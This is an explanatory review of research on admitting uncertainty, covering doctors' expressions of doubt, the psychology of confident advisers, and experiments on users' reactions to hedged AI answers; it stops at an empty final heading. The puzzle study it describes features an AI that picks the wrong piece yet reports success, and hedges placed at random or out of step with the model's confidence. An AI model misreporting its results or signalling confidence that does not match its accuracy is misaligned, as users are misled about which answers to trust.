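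Two weeks later, the patients who had heard the confident version were more satisfied, and 64% of them said they had got better, compared with 39% of those who had heard the doubtful one. Getting a treatment made no difference to satisfaction. This result is discouraging for an honest doctor, because Thomas had no definite diagnosis for any of these patients and the confident version claimed more than he knew.

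There are reasons to be cautious about Thomas's result. He conducted the consultations himself and knew which card he had drawn, so he may have been warmer in the positive ones without meaning to be. The negative version also combined blunt doubt with a lack of reassurance, and he didn't test a statement that offers both doubt and reassurance, such as "I can't be certain, but I've found no sign of anything serious". The result may also be unreliable, since Fassaert, van Dulmen and colleagues (2008), in *Raising positive expectations helps patients with minor ailments*, note that a later randomized trial failed to reproduce it.

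### Do patients follow an uncertain doctor's advice?

Most of the evidence on adherence is about what people say they would do. The parents in the 2018 experiment predicted how they would treat an imaginary child. Johnson and colleagues asked viewers whether they would follow the doctor's instructions if they were the patient, but averaged the answers with those to 18 other questions, including whether they would trust him with their lives. We therefore can't tell from their results whether doubt affected willingness to follow advice in particular. The former cancer patients who wanted a second opinion were also stating an intention, and a second opinion is reasonable when a cancer doctor seems unsure.

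Most studies that recorded patients' behavior didn't examine doctors' expressions of doubt. Fassaert and colleagues analyzed 524 filmed visits to Dutch family doctors for minor complaints. Two weeks later, they asked the 335 patients who had received a prescription whether they had forgotten their medicine, been careless about taking it or stopped early, and 17% admitted to at least one lapse. The researchers also used medical records to see who came back.

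They rated how reassuring, clear and optimistic the doctor was, which is related to uncertainty but isn't the same thing, since a doctor can explain clearly why the cause is unknown. An optimistic forecast was associated with patients feeling better only if the doctor had also explained the complaint clearly. The only link to medicine-taking in the paper's summary is that patients in a good mood took their medicine less faithfully when the doctor listened more attentively. That result is strange, and it could be a fluke because there were so many combinations of mood and communication style to test. People also tend to understate their lapses, and about a third of the patients didn't return the last questionnaire.

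Thomas's earlier trial, *The consultation and the therapeutic illusion* (1978), tracked real behavior. He randomly assigned another 200 patients without a definite diagnosis to one of two approaches. He gave one group a name for their symptoms and a medicine, and told the other group that he had found no evidence of disease and that they needed no treatment. The groups did not differ in how many patients came back within a month or said they got better. But telling patients they have no evidence of disease is also a confident statement, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of admitting doubt.

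No study has randomly assigned real patients to hear a doctor express doubt or not and then checked whether they took the medicine. So the main evidence that admitting uncertainty makes patients ignore advice is 71 parents' predictions about their own behavior.

### Telling patients when to come back

A doctor who is unsure can tell the patient when to come back and what will happen next, which doctors call *safety-netting*. Someone with an unexplained headache might hear, "Come back if it hasn't eased in two weeks, and go to the emergency room if you get a fever and a stiff neck." This advice protects the patient if the first diagnosis is wrong, provided they follow it.

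Doctors often tell patients when to come back without telling them why. In *The role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*, Cox, Hatfield and Fritz found that most of the hospital doctors they interviewed would tell patients to return if they got worse or developed certain warning signs, but very few would make clear that they were unsure of the diagnosis. Some thought that admitting this would lead to needless repeat visits. Others would have mentioned unlikely but serious illnesses, such as cancer, so that patients would return.

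Either group could be right about what patients do. Cox and colleagues' video experiment compared a franker doctor with a more reticent one and found no clear difference in how likely viewers said they were to seek more care if the symptoms persisted or worsened. The estimated rise was 0.31 points out of 10 (99% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.84). This study also measured intentions, and viewers may have meant to return whichever doctor they saw.

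The evidence on return visits is better for children. Burvenich, Bos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children*, reviewed 30 studies, most of them randomized trials. Printed advice reduced the odds of a return visit by 26% compared with usual care (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.87). If 20 in 100 families would otherwise have come back, about 16 would after getting printed advice. They found no such reduction for videos, websites or spoken advice, even though these seemed better than leaflets at teaching parents about the illness. The certainty of the evidence ranged from moderate to very low.

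We can't tell from these trials what admitting doubt contributes. Burvenich and colleagues counted it as one possible part of safety-netting, along with explaining how the illness usually develops, saying where to get help, delaying antibiotics and giving out information about antibiotic misuse. A leaflet could reduce visits by reassuring parents that a cough often lasts for weeks, even if it doesn't mention that the doctor is unsure.

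A fall in return visits isn't obviously good, either. Safety-netting aims to get the right patients to come back, but a leaflet that kept a child with meningitis at home would count as a success on this measure. To judge whether the advice worked, researchers would have to find out which families needed to return and whether they did.

### Which admissions cost trust?

Most of the admissions of uncertainty that did badly gave the patient little besides the doubt. Examples include saying "not sure" or "let's see what happens", and justifying a prescription on the grounds that there was nothing to lose. Doctors did better when they named the likely causes or looked up the answer on the spot. The franker doctor in Cox and colleagues' videos, who lost no detectable trust, also said what to do next. Visible unease seems to be a separate problem, since it lowered trust in the Dutch videos whether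 or not the doctor voiced any doubt.

Some results don't fit this pattern. In Johnson and colleagues' study, the doctor who resolved his doubt by checking a textbook still got the lowest score. Epstein and colleagues' large American survey found no penalty for "I don't know", though the doctors rarely said it. Cousin and colleagues counted gentle phrases such as "maybe" as doubt and still found a penalty for women, so mild wording may not protect everyone.

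Another possible explanation for much of the pattern is that the gentler wordings convey less doubt. Viewers of the computer tape could tell that the doctor was unsure and were still fairly satisfied, which counts against this explanation, but that is a single result from 1986. A better test would vary separately how bluntly the doctor admits uncertainty and whether the doctor offers a plan. Some patients would hear "I don't know what this is, and here is how we'll find out", while others would hear "it's most likely a virus" and nothing more. Researchers would also need to ask patients afterwards how sure they thought the doctor was.

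## Why would doubt lower trust in some cases and raise it in others?

Studies of doctors suggest that some admissions of doubt lower trust and others don't, but few of them tested why. Psychologists who study advice in general have tested several explanations. People may take confidence as a sign of knowledge, then lose trust in a confident adviser when they can see the adviser's mistakes. They may dislike advisers who seem unsure but accept forecasts that allow for chance. Or they may react to the format, so that a vague warning lowers trust more than a numerical range does. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions about an assistant that hedges.

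### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

The *confidence heuristic* is the rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the advisers agreed on whether each stock was likely to rise and were right on 18 of the 24, but one was 15 percentage points more confident. For example, when the moderate adviser said 65%, the overconfident one said 80%.

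According to Wake Forest University's press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser. In the third experiment, confidence also affected how many correct forecasts the students thought each adviser had made, although the two records were identical.

Another possible explanation for this result is that students judged the advisers one stock at a time, which can make an overconfident adviser look more accurate. Suppose the moderate adviser gives each of four stocks a 75% chance of rising, the overconfident one gives each 90%, and three of them rise. The moderate adviser's estimate matches the actual rate exactly and has the lower total squared error (0.75 against 0.84). But the overconfident adviser is closer to the outcome on three of the four stocks.

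People also differ in what they infer from confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did badly took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify being certain.

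### What happens when people can check

In one experiment from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), as described in The Psychologist magazine, two witnesses disagreed about a car accident, and people at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the less confident one more credible.

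Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded that people assume an adviser's confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they get evidence about whether it is. This assumption is reasonable because confident people often know more, but it misleads people when an adviser sounds equally sure of everything.

Sah and colleagues then varied whether people could check an adviser's accuracy. In their second experiment, 377 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from five photographs of the head and shoulders. They could revise each guess after an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body named a ten-pound range. Advisers were either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either always right or always wrong. One group learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, a second never did, and a third could pay to find out.

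| Feedback | Adviser's accuracy | Credibility if confident | Credibility if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Always right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Free | Always wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| None | Right and wrong combined | 3.54 | 3.20 |

When feedback was free, participants rated accurate advisers almost as highly when they were unsure as when they were confident, but rated inaccurate advisers lower when they were confident. (Participants in an earlier experiment rated accurate advisers slightly lower when they were unsure, at 3.67 against 4.00.) Without feedback, participants rated confident advisers higher whether or not they were right.

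The researchers also measured how far people moved toward the advice:

$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{|\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first guess}|}$$

People's scores show how far they moved from their first guess toward the adviser's estimate. Somebody who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 160 scores 0.5, because they moved half the distance. Without feedback, people averaged 0.93 with confident advisers and 0.60 with unsure ones. With free feedback, the adviser's accuracy made a clear difference to the score, but the adviser's confidence did not.

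The results are more worrying for the group that had to pay for feedback. People with a confident adviser bought it an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 times for those with an unsure one. So confidence made people less likely to discover that an adviser was wrong. People also followed confident advisers more closely, though they didn't rate them as clearly more credible.

The inaccurate advisers were unusually easy to spot because they missed by at least two ten-pound bands on five photographs in a row. Price and Stone's students also got feedback but still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that those students had less reason to pay attention, because they apparently had no money at stake, and that a 15-point gap in confidence may have been too small to look like overconfidence.

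### Two advisers and ten forecasts

Feedback can reverse how people rank two advisers. Suppose Alex and Sam each make ten forecasts and get six right. Alex is sure every time, while Sam is sure about the six correct forecasts and says "I'm not sure" about the other four.

| | Alex | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Forecasts made with confidence | 10 | 6 |
| Confident forecasts that were correct | 6 of 10 | 6 of 6 |

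Listeners who never learn the outcomes can judge the advisers only by their confidence. If they assume that a confident forecast is correct and that an unsure one has a 50% chance of being correct, they expect Alex to get ten forecasts right and Sam to get eight (the six confident ones and half of the four unsure ones), so they rank Alex first.

Listeners who do learn the outcomes rank Sam first. They see that both advisers got six forecasts right, but that only Sam's confidence helps them tell which forecasts to use. If they act only on confident forecasts, they make four mistakes with Alex and none with Sam, though they have to look elsewhere for help on the four that Sam was unsure about.

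Sam could do well even without feedback if listeners hear all ten forecasts. Palmeira and Heath found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to the next, even if they were less confident on average. But a listener who hears only one forecast can't notice that variation.

Occasional checks may not expose Alex. Listeners who check two of the ten forecasts at random have a one in three chance of finding no mistake (6/10 × 5/9). A more accurate adviser's mistakes are even harder to find. If someone is right 95% of the time and always sounds certain, ten random checks would find no error about 60% of the time.

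### An unsure adviser or an uncertain forecast?

"I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" and "There's a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" both express doubt, but only the first describes the speaker's own uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 people to test whether listeners treat the two differently. In most of the studies, participants read advice based on betting markets and then predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games.

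To separate the two kinds of doubt, the researchers varied them independently, following this pattern:

| | Certain advice | Uncertain advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confident adviser | "The Cubs will win." | "There's a 57% chance the Cubs will win." |
| Unsure adviser | "I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win." | "I'm not sure, but I think there's a 57% chance the Cubs will win." |

The rows compare advisers who seem sure with those who seem unsure, and the columns compare forecasts that allow for chance with those that don't. Participants rated advisers lower when they seemed unsure, but not when their forecasts gave a percentage or a range of scores, or said that one team was "more likely" to win. The ratings covered how competent and trustworthy the adviser seemed and how persuasive the advice was, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*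 (2020).

In two further studies, participants chose between advisers. When one adviser gave certain advice and the other gave an approximate percentage chance, more than 80% of people chose the adviser who gave the percentage, according to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the paper at length.

However, participants disliked "will probably win", which means almost the same as "is more likely to win". If people simply tolerated doubt about the world, both phrases should have done equally well. People may also have preferred percentages partly because they contain more information than "I'm not sure". Sports fans know that nobody can be certain of a result, but they might be less forgiving of an adviser who gave a 57% chance that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

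A simpler comparison avoids the problem of extra information, because both versions give the same facts. Løhre and Teigen (2020), in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, asked 259 people to read about leaders who had to choose between two options, such as two innovation projects. Some leaders said "I am quite uncertain" which option was more promising, and others said "It is quite uncertain". People rated the leaders who said "It is quite uncertain" as more competent, by 0.97 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person). The gap shrank to 0.29 in a second experiment, where it could have been due to chance. Across the larger series in Løhre and Teigen (2023), *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, it averaged 0.45.

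This fits the suspicion that "Nobody knows" protects a doctor's reputation better than "I don't know". In the second experiment, people also thought more highly of leaders who delayed their decision so they could gather information than of leaders who chose while uncertain. Most participants said they wanted leaders to be open about their doubts, though a large minority preferred them to appear confident.

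People may not use advice even if they rate it highly. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested whether people followed advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn money for accurate predictions. Participants made a prediction, saw the adviser's, and in most of the studies chose which to submit. Half the advice was a single best guess, such as 45 points in a football game. The other half added a range to the best guess, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice at least slightly more often when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always statistically clear.

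The range may help because it shows people when their own guess is far off. In ten of the studies the adviser was a statistical model instead of a person, so people can accept doubt expressed in numbers from a machine. But a model that predicts football scores is very different from a chatbot that discusses headaches, so people may respond differently to the chatbot's doubt.

### Numerical ranges and vague warnings

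*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) looked at doubt about facts that somebody could in principle establish, such as how many people are out of work, rather than forecasts of events that nobody can know yet. In the first experiment, 1,122 people in the UK read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One version added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and another said that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

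| Average rating across the three topics | No uncertainty | Range | Warning in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number (1 to 7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by a full point but trust in the writers by only about a third of a point. In a pooled analysis of four experiments, the warning also lowered trust in the number more than trust in the source (by 0.55 and 0.21 standard deviations), as did the range (by 0.15 and 0.03). Readers could therefore doubt a figure without thinking much less of the people who produced it. No format clearly raised trust above the level for a plain number.

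Doubt expressed in numbers can also lower trust. In the third experiment, a range with a best estimate didn't clearly lower trust in the number, but a range without one lowered it about as much as an explicit warning did. So did writing "±99,000" after the estimate. Readers may want a best guess as well as the limits around it. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust either, but readers didn't notice that it expressed doubt.

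The verbal warning also made the numbers seem much more uncertain than the range did. In the fourth experiment, van der Bles and colleagues used a nationally representative sample to compare people who were told of some uncertainty with people who weren't. They found that how uncertain the number seemed could statistically account for the whole loss of trust. This may also explain why the warning did worse than the range, though they didn't test that. "Somewhat higher or lower" sets no limit on the error, so readers may imagine a larger one. Perhaps a verbal warning that conveyed exactly as much doubt as the range would reduce trust no more than the range did.

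The researchers also ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the 3.9% rate made the rate seem slightly more uncertain but caused no detectable loss of trust in the figure or the statisticians. These readers had volunteered for a survey and already trusted the statisticians, so less trusting readers might react differently. No version included an explicit verbal warning, so the test couldn't compare one with the range.

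### One exchange and repeated use

Most of these experiments were short, so what the explanations predict for repeated use is partly extrapolation:

| Explanation | A single exchange | Repeated use |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence signals knowledge | Any noticeable doubt lowers trust | The adviser who hedges more remains less trusted |
| People punish confident mistakes | Confidence wins, because nobody has checked yet | Hedging pays off if it matches the mistakes and people discover them |
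| People dislike unsure advisers, not uncertain advice | "I'm not sure" costs trust, but "a 70% chance" doesn't | Frequent self-doubt keeps costing trust, while frequent percentages don't |
| Format matters | A vague warning costs more than a range with a best estimate | The same, though people can also check whether the ranges were accurate |

These predictions differ most clearly on the effect of feedback. If people just like confidence, seeing an adviser's record shouldn't change how they rank advisers, but in Sah and colleagues' experiments it did. However, *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that participants discounted overconfident advisers much less than they should have. They also made too little use of changes in an adviser's confidence from one question to the next, even when those changes were highly predictive. With Sam, that would mean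 underusing some of the most useful information available.

Feedback matters less for numerical ranges. In three of their later studies, Gaertig and Simmons varied whether people could see the adviser's past performance, and this didn't change the effect of adding a range. Over time, though, people could check whether about three quarters of an adviser's 75% ranges contain the right answer. They can't check a vague warning like "it could be somewhat higher or lower", because no outcome can show that it was wrong.

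## What do users do when an AI gives an answer but says it is unsure?

Users tend to believe a hedged answer less and to agree with it less often. Whether this helps them depends on which answers are hedged and whether they have better information available. In one experiment, random hedges made people more accurate because they could look things up. In another, well-placed hedges made people better at judging the AI's answers but no better at answering the questions.

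### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the early experiments, run in September 2023 with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to answer from memory or with a quick search. They could use any source, and most also saw answers from an AI search engine. The researchers had collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

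One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For two other groups, the researchers added a hedge to the start of half the answers, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). They chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. A fourth group had no AI.

| | No hedges | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No AI |
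|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers, made them agree with it less often and raised their accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges changed all three measures in the same direction, but the changes were smaller and could be due to chance. Accuracy didn't clearly differ between the two hedged groups, so the study doesn't show that first-person hedges work better as warnings.

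People who read first-person hedges were also less keen to use the system, even though all three groups that saw the AI's answers rated its trustworthiness similarly. Those ratings covered qualities such as its ability and integrity.

The random hedges improved accuracy even though they couldn't point to the errors. Participants were relying heavily on a system that was right only half the time, so anything that prompted them to check for themselves was likely to help. People in the first-person group said they had done their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers, compared with 23% of the unhedged answers. The people with no AI, nearly all of whom searched, had the highest accuracy.

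Kim and colleagues also looked separately at the questions the AI got right and the ones it got wrong:

| Participants' correct final answers | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| No hedges | 89% | 33% |
| "I'm not sure" group, unhedged answers | 93% | 44% |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| "It's not clear" group, unhedged answers | 95% | 33% |
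| "It's not clear" group, hedged answers | 83% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" seem to have helped only on the answers that included them. On wrong answers without a hedge, the group that saw impersonal hedges did no better than people who never saw a hedge, but the group that saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" did better. Perhaps the first-person wording made people doubt the system, while the impersonal wording made them doubt only the answer in front of them.

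Participants' explanations fit this idea. Asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The leaders in Løhre and Teigen's study also made a worse impression when they used first-person wording. But Kim and colleagues had not planned to compare the two groups' explanations, and the percentages are imprecise, so the difference could disappear in a larger study.

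Hedges of either kind only partly solved the problem. When the AI hedged a wrong answer, participants still got only about half of those questions right, while people without the AI got 65% right.

### Matching the hedge to the model's own confidence

A real assistant could hedge when its confidence is low rather than at random. Developers can estimate that confidence from the probabilities the model gives to different answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of hedging would help people judge a model's answers. They showed 301 people answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions from one of three language models. Each person read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each was correct.

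The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a person rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone guessing would score 50%, and a perfect judge would score 100%. The model's internal confidence can be scored the same way.

In the first experiment, people read the models' ordinary explanations and scored only about 60%. In the second, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence.

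| Model | Model's own confidence | People reading ordinary explanations | People reading matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM2 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 69% |

When the wording of an answer matched the model's internal confidence, the gap between people's judgment and the model's shrank by between a third and two thirds. People also overestimated the models less. A simple three-level hedge can therefore convey much of a model's internal confidence.

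These figures may be a little high because the researchers chose the cut-offs for "not sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was 65% instead of 69%, which is still better than 59%. Also, no participant used an assistant whose hedges consistently matched its confidence. People might pay more attention to hedges after learning that they are reliable, or less after getting used to them.

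Matched wording helped people judge the AI better, but those who also answered multiple-choice questions themselves didn't get more of them right. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was unreliable, but they didn't know enough to improve on it. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedges helped them get more answers right.

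Length mattered as well as wording. People were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident when they saw only an answer and a statement of certainty. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant says "I'm not sure" and then argues for its answer at length, the argument may partly undo the warning.

### Is a moderate hedge best?

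Xu, Song and Lee tested how the strength of an AI's hedges affects users. In their study, 156 people played Codenames, a game in which players use a one-word clue to find the right words on a board, with help from an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. People whose AI expressed medium uncertainty trusted it most, were most satisfied and performed best, whether or not its advice was accurate.

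Expressing the same moderate doubt about good and bad advice can't help users tell them apart, so the hedges probably helped in some other way. Perhaps moderate doubt suits Codenames because its clues are deliberately ambiguous. An AI may seem foolish if it is sure of its guess and useless if it is very unsure. That could explain the higher trust and satisfaction, but it doesn't obviously explain the better play.

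People expect to guess when they play Codenames, but not when they ask about a drug dose. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who read "somewhat sure" believed the answer less than people who read "sure", so moderate doubt doesn't generally make an answer more believable. How strongly an AI should hedge may depend on how likely its answer is to be wrong.

### When a tentative chatbot still sounds confident

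A hedge can also fail because people don't notice it. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's fever. Some replies had a confident tone and others a tentative one. Participants generally rated the chatbot as sounding confident on a seven-point scale, whatever its tone.

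Averaging the published ratings for the individual replies gives this pattern:

| How confident the chatbot sounded (1 to 7) | Confident tone | Tentative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 5.4 (five replies) | 5.3 (five replies) |
| Inaccurate advice | 4.0 (three replies) | 4.1 (two replies) |

Tone made almost no difference to how confident participants thought the chatbot sounded, but they rated it more than a point less confident when its advice was inaccurate. This is strange, because one inaccurate reply was the flat statement "Heartburn is never dangerous." Participants may have been rating how much they believed the chatbot instead of how sure it sounded.

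The study can't isolate the effect of tone because its design was *uncrossed*, meaning that people didn't see the same advice in both tones. The replies varied in accuracy, tone and whether they carried a disclaimer, but each health problem had only three replies to cover the eight possible combinations. The one inaccurate reply was confident for the rash, the heartburn and the fever, but tentative for the chest pain and the headache. Differences in ratings could therefore reflect the tone, the advice or the disclaimer. Everyone also saw the replies in the same order, so earlier ones could have influenced how people judged later ones.

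The tentative replies may not have been very tentative. One of them, "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", sounds more like reassurance than doubt. Denecke and Gabarron did not check whether the two sets of replies differed in tone, so we can't tell whether people ignored the doubt or there was little to notice. The result doesn't conflict with those of Kim and Steyvers, whose hedged answers opened with the doubt.

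Even so, many people would express doubt with "probably", and the study suggests that readers may miss it, just as patients may miss a doctor's doubt. According to an AI summary that no human coder checked, some participants did write in their comments that words like "probably" and "maybe" lowered their confidence.

Some of the replies also included disclaimers, such as a reminder that the chatbot was an AI and couldn't diagnose. These weren't consistently linked to whether people said they would seek a second opinion. A disclaimer on every answer has the same weakness as a constant hedge.

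### Do hedges help users catch errors?

To catch errors, users need to reject wrong answers more often without also rejecting many right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with a puzzle. A person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place where, but can't see what the AI does. The AI has 24 similar-looking pieces and can't see the pattern. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one and still report success.

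The researchers recruited 210 people in the UK to read recordings of such exchanges and take the role of the person giving instructions. After each of the AI's messages, participants said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to check or explain it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had chosen the right piece in about 36% of the moves.

Each participant saw one version of the messages:

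| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79% | 78% |
| Exact description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original messages, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. An exact description of the piece helped them reject wrong moves even without a hedge, because they could compare it with what they had asked for. Adding hedges to the wrong moves lowered acceptance of them by about the same amount again, and people then did about as well as those who could see the board.

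To create the well-placed hedges, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance. No real assistant could place hedges this well, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong, and then it could correct them.

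The more realistic version based its hedges on the AI's own uncertainty. The model estimated how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and the researchers added a hedge whenever the probability was spread widely over several pieces. When wrong moves were hedged, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, but this could be due to chance. When right moves were hedged by mistake, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, though the researchers didn't test this drop separately.

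The 16-point drop isn't statistically clear, but each group had only about 42 people, so the hedges may still have affected how often people accepted wrong moves. Comparing the two kinds of hedge is more informative. People accepted right moves 37 points more often than wrong ones when the hedges were well placed, but only 10 points more often with the AI's own hedges. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

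The AI's hedges were also barely better than random ones. About 69% of them fell on wrong moves, but about 64% of all the moves were wrong. In this study, the model's reported confidence was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an AI's stated uncertainty is a very poor guide to its errors. The confidence of Steyvers and colleagues' models was a better guide, and it was useful to people.

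Participants could not tell good hedges from bad ones. They thought the AI sounded about equally unsure in both versions, and they became less willing to accept an answer when it was hedged. They might have learned the difference with longer use and feedback.

Poelitz and colleagues say Kim and colleagues' hedges lowered reliance without improving accuracy, but Kim and colleagues reported the nine-point gain in accuracy. When the AI hedged, Kim and colleagues' participants could look up the answer, while people judging the puzzle could only weigh the AI's message against the instruction.

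### What hedges might do to 100 answers

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and users respond as they did in the puzzle experiment. If the assistant never hedges, users accept 79% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones. If it hedges all 40 wrong answers and no others, they accept 74% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones.

We can also use the acceptance rates for the AI's own hedges to estimate what would happen if the assistant hedged a random half of its answers. These rates are less reliable, since most of the differences behind them could be due to chance.

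| Which answers the assistant hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 60 | 24 of 40 |
| All the wrong ones | 44 of 60 | 14 of 40 |
| A random half | 36 of 60 | 21 of 40 |

With well-placed hedges, users accept ten fewer wrong answers and three fewer right ones. Total acceptance falls from 71 answers to 58, but the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 67% to 76%. The drop in acceptance would look like a loss of trust to someone who counted only how often users agreed.

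The random hedges lead users to reject eleven right answers and only three wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is almost four times as bad as rejecting a right one. That could well be true of a drug dose, where rejecting a right answer might mean a call to a pharmacist, but is unlikely to be true of a film recommendation.

The result also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose it gets 95 answers right and 5 wrong, and hedges on exactly the 5 wrong ones. At the same acceptance rates, users would reject about one more wrong answer but also about five more right ones. In practice they would probably reject fewer right answers than that, because an assistant that seldom hedges gives people less reason to doubt its other answers. The five-point fall in acceptance of right moves may also have been due to chance.

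### Showing which part of an answer is doubtful

A long answer can contain both reliable and doubtful claims, and a single hedge at the start doesn't show which are which. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detail about the uncertainty would help. They gave 192 people in the United States eight hard medical questions from the collection Kim and colleagues used. An AI answered half of them correctly, and participants could check its answers through links or a search panel.

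The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no information about the answer's uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with a score for each claim. The last group saw the answer with its less certain words shaded in red.

| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Each reasoning step | Each word |
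|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Clicked a link | 56% | no clear change | 32% | no clear change |
| Searched the web | 34% | no clear change | 25% | no clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Correct final answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the displays clearly changed accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, including when it was wrong. The diagram of reasoning steps made people check less, although it also left them less sure of their own answers.

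The word shading may have backfired because it shows how likely the model was to choose each word, and a model can assign high probability to the wording of a false claim. If only a few words in a false answer are red, users may assume the rest is correct. The diagram may have reduced checking because it seemed to cover both sides already. One participant who saw it didn't check because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

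The experiment can't confirm these possible explanations, because the displays differed in more than their level of detail. Each used a different format, two different methods produced the scores, and the diagram added arguments that the other groups did not see in that form. The researchers also kept overconfident scores, since current methods often produce them. More detail might help if the scores identified mistakes more reliably.

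The results show that expressing uncertainty can make people less careful. A hedge like "I'm not sure" gives people little to examine except the answer. When a display seems to do the checking for them, people may skip a web search that would have found the mistake.

### When lower trust is a good result

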